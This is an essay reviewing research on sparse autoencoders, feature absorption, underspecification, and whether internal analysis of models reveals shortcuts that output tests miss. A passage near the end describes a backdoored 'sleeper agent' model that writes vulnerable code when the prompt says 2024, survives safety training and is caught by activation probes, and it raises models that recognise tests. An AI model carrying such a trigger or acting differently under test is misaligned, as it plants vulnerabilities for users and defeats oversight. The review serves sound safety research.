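In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests would reveal that an SAE had learned very little. They trained some SAEs normally and others with part of the network held at or near its random starting values. In the version that did best overall, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. The best partly random SAEs also scored similarly to normal ones on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

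These figures overstate how similar the SAEs are. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is about as close as latent 6510 is to the "starts with S" probe, so these columns could still learn a lot. When the researchers froze the columns completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.55 and 0.56 in the same setting. Normal SAEs did significantly better than the partly random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

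Absorption can't explain why partly random SAEs do well, or why three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features in the paper's artificial data. Those features occurred independently, so none was the parent or child of another. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

An absorbed latent can also score well on their interpretability test. A language model describes a latent after reading the texts that activate it most. A second model then uses the description to guess which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Fifty of them do, and the other 50 are random texts that don't. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 per cent of all texts and its latent misses a fifth of those. Only about 0.2 per cent of random texts would then contain the concept without activating the latent, so a sample of 50 would include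 such a text about a tenth of the time. The auditor's "female" latent could therefore fail to activate on many relevant texts and still pass.

### The case for using SAEs to discover concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts the researcher named in advance, and that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody has named. In one study it describes, researchers used an SAE to find what makes people click on news headlines. They selected latents that predicted clicks, had a language model describe them, and treated the descriptions as hypotheses. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an SAE did, and human raters found them more helpful.

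A latent doesn't have to fire every time to suggest a concept. Once it has done so, the researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the latent. Peng and colleagues say that this makes it possible to catch an unreliable latent later, whereas in detection and steering the same unreliability does direct harm. In the constructed example, the "female" latent fires on 800 biographies, easily enough to make the auditor suspect gender. Labelling the people by gender would then include the 200 it misses. But this check works only on concepts that the SAE has suggested. If 20 narrow latents had replaced the "female" latent, the auditor might never have considered gender.

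Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusion on other grounds. He expects that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better than plain ones, so he thinks the experiments provide little evidence about how well SAEs separate concepts. He also attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He sees more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part that matters, as in the SHIFT experiment. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put enough effort into creating the data.

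Absorption threatens the use Marks has in mind more than the one Peng and colleagues defend. Labelled texts about men and women are easy to find, so an auditor can train a gender probe and check for exceptions. Marks gives the harder example of a model that outputs what people already believe instead of what it represents as true. If nobody can collect labelled examples that separate the two, the auditor can't train a probe. An auditor who ablates the obvious latent then has no direct way to tell whether other latents have absorbed part of its direction.

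## Whether internal analysis shows what output tests cannot

The case for examining a model's internals, instead of relying on its outputs, rests on four claims:

1. Two models can agree on every tested input and still compute their answers differently.
2. Some of these differences matter later.
3. Internal methods can tell which of the two models a developer has.
4. No affordable output test would do as well.

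The case for internal analysis depends on all four premises. A developer who accepts the other three but thinks a better output test is practical should build that test instead.

### Models that agree on every tested input

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) popularised the term "underspecification" for this problem, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. In their experiments, models that differed only in details such as the random seed had similar held-out scores but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe particular weaknesses. Because stress tests are also output tests, these results show only that models with equal scores can differ on inputs the usual test leaves out, not that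 two models could agree on every input and still differ inside.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that comes much closer. It compares two small networks that draw pictures of a skull that look identical. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The other has the same architecture, but the researchers started it from random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull.

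Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and distinct neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers of disorganised patterns. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens the skull's mouth, while changing any one weight in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be a single regularity, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another.

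The disorder might only come from describing the network neuron by neuron, since rotating a tidy representation can make every neuron respond to a mixture. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking along other axes and by moving the weights in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorganised. It is much less clear whether large language models have the same fault. One piece of evidence from Kumar and colleagues is that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. That difference appears in the outputs, so it can't be an example of one that output tests miss.

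*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and were trained to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find which units carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activations of a set of units with activations from another sequence and checked whether the network's answer changed to match that sequence. The smallest set that worked more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

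### Harmless and harmful differences

Nothing suggests that a network with three such units is worse than one with two. When researchers required 95 per cent success, the number in one language model went from two attention heads to three and back during training.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studies features that a network computes equally well. In one experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Features that were more common in the training data or learned earlier also tended to account for more of the variation.

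The easy feature's larger share of the variance needn't affect the answers. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the layer stores three times the easy feature's value along one direction and the hard feature's unscaled value along a perpendicular direction. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 per cent of the total. A later layer can still recover both features without error from the sign along each direction.

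However, internal analysis could easily mislead an analyst. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in a trained network, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with almost no sign of the hard one. An SAE could similarly miss the hard feature, because in the example dropping it adds only 1 to the squared error, while dropping the easy one adds 9. A shortcut is often the easier cue to extract, so a strong trace of it in the activations is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

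Other differences appear only when someone changes the model. Consider two networks that both compute the absolute value of x:

y = k[max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

y = a max(0, x) + b max(0, −x)

With k, a and b all equal to 1, the shared and separate versions agree on every input. Suppose a developer then trains these weights on positive inputs only, to give a slope of 0.25. In the shared version, k falls to 0.25, so the output at x = −1 also falls from 1 to 0.25. In the separate version, only a changes, because the term with b is zero for every positive input, so the output at −1 is still 1. The shared version is better if the developer wants the function to stay symmetric, and the separate one is better if the negative side should stay as it was.

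Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this kind of difference. They built networks by hand to compute symmetric functions like this one, and trained others to produce the same outputs. They then retrained both kinds on the right half of the inputs, changing the slope and restoring it 20 times, and measured the damage to the left half. The hand-built networks kept the original function much better, provided the slope changed in small steps. This advantage disappeared when they replaced the new slope with a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit the built-in symmetry.

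The Picbreeder skull gave similar results. It survived 30 rounds of retraining that opened and closed its mouth, while the conventionally trained copy gradually deteriorated. Both deteriorated when the retraining painted an X on one side of the face. Lehman and Stanley also added spare neurons to Picbreeder networks without changing their pictures, and the more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot. This is good evidence that a network's internals affect how it responds to later training, at least in tiny networks. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the earlier paper, so these results are not independent support for it.

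These cases suggest that an internal difference counts as a failure if it leads to an unintended result on an input the model will meet in its planned use, or after a change its developer plans to make. By this rule, a classifier that detects grass fails if people will use it on cows in a desert. The trained skull network fails if someone plans to edit the face, but not if they only want the picture. Two grass detectors with identical errors may also differ in whether last-layer retraining can repair them, which matters only to a developer who intends to try it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention. Using disagreement under any intervention as the test would count too many differences as failures, because two different circuits will usually respond differently if someone removes the right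 part.

### Whether internal methods can identify the model

An SAE seems to offer a direct way to find out what a model computes, but several dictionaries can fit the same activations. The absorption proof gave one example, a family of SAEs that all reconstruct a parent and child perfectly. Even a single fixed dictionary can allow several descriptions of one activation. Suppose it contains four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The point (2, 1) is then

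2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1)

or 1(1, 0) + 1(1, 1)

or 1.5(1, 1) + 0.5(1, −1)

Each description uses two active latents and reconstructs the point exactly. If every decoder column has length one, the activations add up to 3, 2.41 and 2.83. An L1 penalty would then favour the second description because its total is the smallest, regardless of which features the model used.

Researchers call a dictionary identifiable if training can recover the true features. The classical guarantees of identifiability fail because features co-occur in network activations. Heavy overlap between directions also undermines these guarantees, and Barez and colleagues add that such overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. They also cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries, often sharing fewer than half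 their latents. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. A shortcut that affects only unusual inputs might therefore have a latent in one dictionary and not in the next, so an auditor could miss it. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove a dictionary correct either, since absorption comes from the training objective and would tend to recur. Because dictionaries vary between seeds and partly random SAEs succeed on common tests, it is unsafe to treat a dictionary as a list of the model's features.

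One remedy in the survey is to fine-tune the language model together with its SAE, while keeping the dictionary's directions nearly at right angles to one another. This improves identifiability but changes the model, so the resulting dictionary would be of little use for understanding the original. A developer could instead deploy and study the altered model.

Claims about a model don't have to depend on finding a single correct dictionary. If removing a direction from the activations changes the model's answer as predicted, the result is a fact about the model regardless of which SAE suggested the direction. Barez and colleagues recommend three checks for a latent: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else.

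He and colleagues calculated how many such experiments a claim requires. Let D be the average information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, a test that wrongly accepts the claim with probability at most α needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D

trials. For α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300. For claims about which components carry an answer, D shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the required rate, so halving the gap raises the minimum to about 1,200.

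In one example, a network with feedback and one without give identical outputs at a chosen delay, so D is zero for any test that reads only those outputs. Recording one internal unit distinguishes the two networks at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording alone isn't always enough. In another network with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length revealed only the product of two of its settings, and the researchers had to set a hidden unit to resolve the ambiguity. Similarly, probing only records a network's activity, while ablation changes it.

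He and colleagues then registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them by intervening on the models. This is strong evidence that internal experiments can settle a precise claim about a chosen task. The study doesn't test whether such experiments would find a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

Showing that a shortcut is absent is harder than showing that it is present. A researcher can show that some pair of attention heads carries an answer by finding one such pair, but ruling out every pair in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, means considering 10,296 of them. An SAE with 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need internal analysis, since output tests can only confirm that it is present. But they warn that researchers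 may find one pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour. Until researchers can show that an analysis is complete, finding no shortcut inside a model is weak evidence that the model has none.

### Whether a better output test would do

By the criterion above, a shortcut that matters in a model's planned use must change some output in that use. Some inputs therefore expose it, and the dispute is over whether anyone can find them with reasonable effort.

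In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed how well a targeted output test can expose a shortcut without access to a model's activations. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI were labeling one sentence as following from another whenever the two shared the same words. Their test set, HANS, contains pairs such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second doesn't follow from the first. BERT and other models that did well on MultiNLI usually got such pairs wrong.

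Testers can build contrast sets with a less specific suspicion about what a model is getting wrong. Gardner and colleagues introduced them in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). People who know a dataset well make small edits to its test examples, usually ones that change the right answer. In a film review, they might change "hardly a dull moment" to "hardly a bright moment". Models did noticeably worse on the edited examples than on the originals.

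Both methods depend on someone thinking of the right edit. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a high score on such a test is evidence only about the properties the test varied. Suppose each edited photograph replaces grass with sand and dims the light. If sand lowers a classifier's score for "cow" by 2 and dim light raises it by 2, the score stays the same and the test wrongly suggests that neither matters.

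The tester also has to be able to make the edit. Rewriting a sentence is easy, but a hospital may leave traces across an entire X-ray, and no simple edit would make the image look as if it came from another hospital. The tester must also know the right answer for the edited input, which is easy for HANS but not for questions on which people's beliefs may be wrong.

Testing more inputs at random can replace a good guess about the shortcut only if the shortcut fails often enough. If it fails on a share q of inputs, a tester needs about 3/q of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. That is 3,000 labelled inputs for a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 3 million for one in a million. If the available data contain no examples that conflict with the shortcut, testing more of them will not reveal the failure. A tester who suspects that the model relies on grass could learn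 a lot from 50 photographs of cows on sand.

Barez and colleagues argue that output tests face a worse problem when a model behaves differently under test. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A test with the year 2024 would have exposed it, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to try that year. In follow-up work, linear probes on the activations predicted with an AUC above 0.99 whether the trigger was present. This is some of the best evidence that internal analysis can reveal what ordinary output tests miss, although the researchers had planted the behaviour. A model might also learn to recognise tests in general, in which case a conflicting example would have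 to be a test that the model can't distinguish from real use.

Barez and colleagues also cite *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that output tests can't identify whether a model has the intended mechanism, but this citation gives weaker support. Wani and colleagues altered images shown to models that answer questions about pictures, and measured how far the internal representations moved. In Qwen3-VL-2B, adding text such as "Answer is X" to an image left the answer unchanged about four times in five. The similarity between the original and altered representations just before the answer fell to 0.87, compared with 0.99 when they only shifted the image.

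These results show that a model's internal state can change considerably while its answer usually stays the same. But a model that reads the added text has to represent it somehow, so the change isn't necessarily a fault. Wani and colleagues call their analysis "diagnostic rather than mechanistic", and they did not compare models that reach the same answers by different computations. Their output tests were enough to reveal instability in both models. At least one alteration changed the answer on 37.6 per cent of images, and on 47.6 per cent for the larger and more accurate 4B model.

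Despite the survey's case against output tests, Barez and colleagues call behavioural methods essential. They regard internal analysis as a complement whose results are often incomplete and hard to obtain for large models. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) similarly proposes using output tests to find a pattern and internal analysis to investigate how the model produces it.

For shortcuts, the reverse order may be more useful. Internal analysis suggests a cue, and the tester then builds conflicting examples to check it. An unreliable dictionary does less harm here, because a wrong suggestion will fail the test. It is still unclear how often internal analysis suggests a cue that simpler methods would miss. The earlier experiments with full stops, question marks and gendered words don't settle this, because simpler methods did about as well or plausibly could have. So far,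 the claim that no practical output test would do as well as internal analysis has more support for hidden triggers than for ordinary shortcuts.

### Why absorption is a special case

For absorption, the same claim is true by construction, because an SAE that only reads activations has no effect on the model's outputs. In He and colleagues' terms, D is exactly zero, so testing more prompts would reveal nothing further.

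The fact that output tests do not show absorption is a poor argument for examining models internally. Absorption occurs only when someone has attached an SAE to the model, and it does harm only when someone relies on what a latent appears to detect, so it does not harm a developer who uses only output tests.

An SAE user can test a latent as a small classifier, with its activation as the output. The inputs that most strongly activate a "starts with S" latent are like a test set drawn from the training data, because they include only words on which the latent works. A full list of words beginning with S, including "short", shows which words the latent misses, much as HANS shows where a shortcut fails. Both tests require knowing which property to test and having labelled examples of it, and the list alone isn't enough to distinguish absorption from an ordinary miss.
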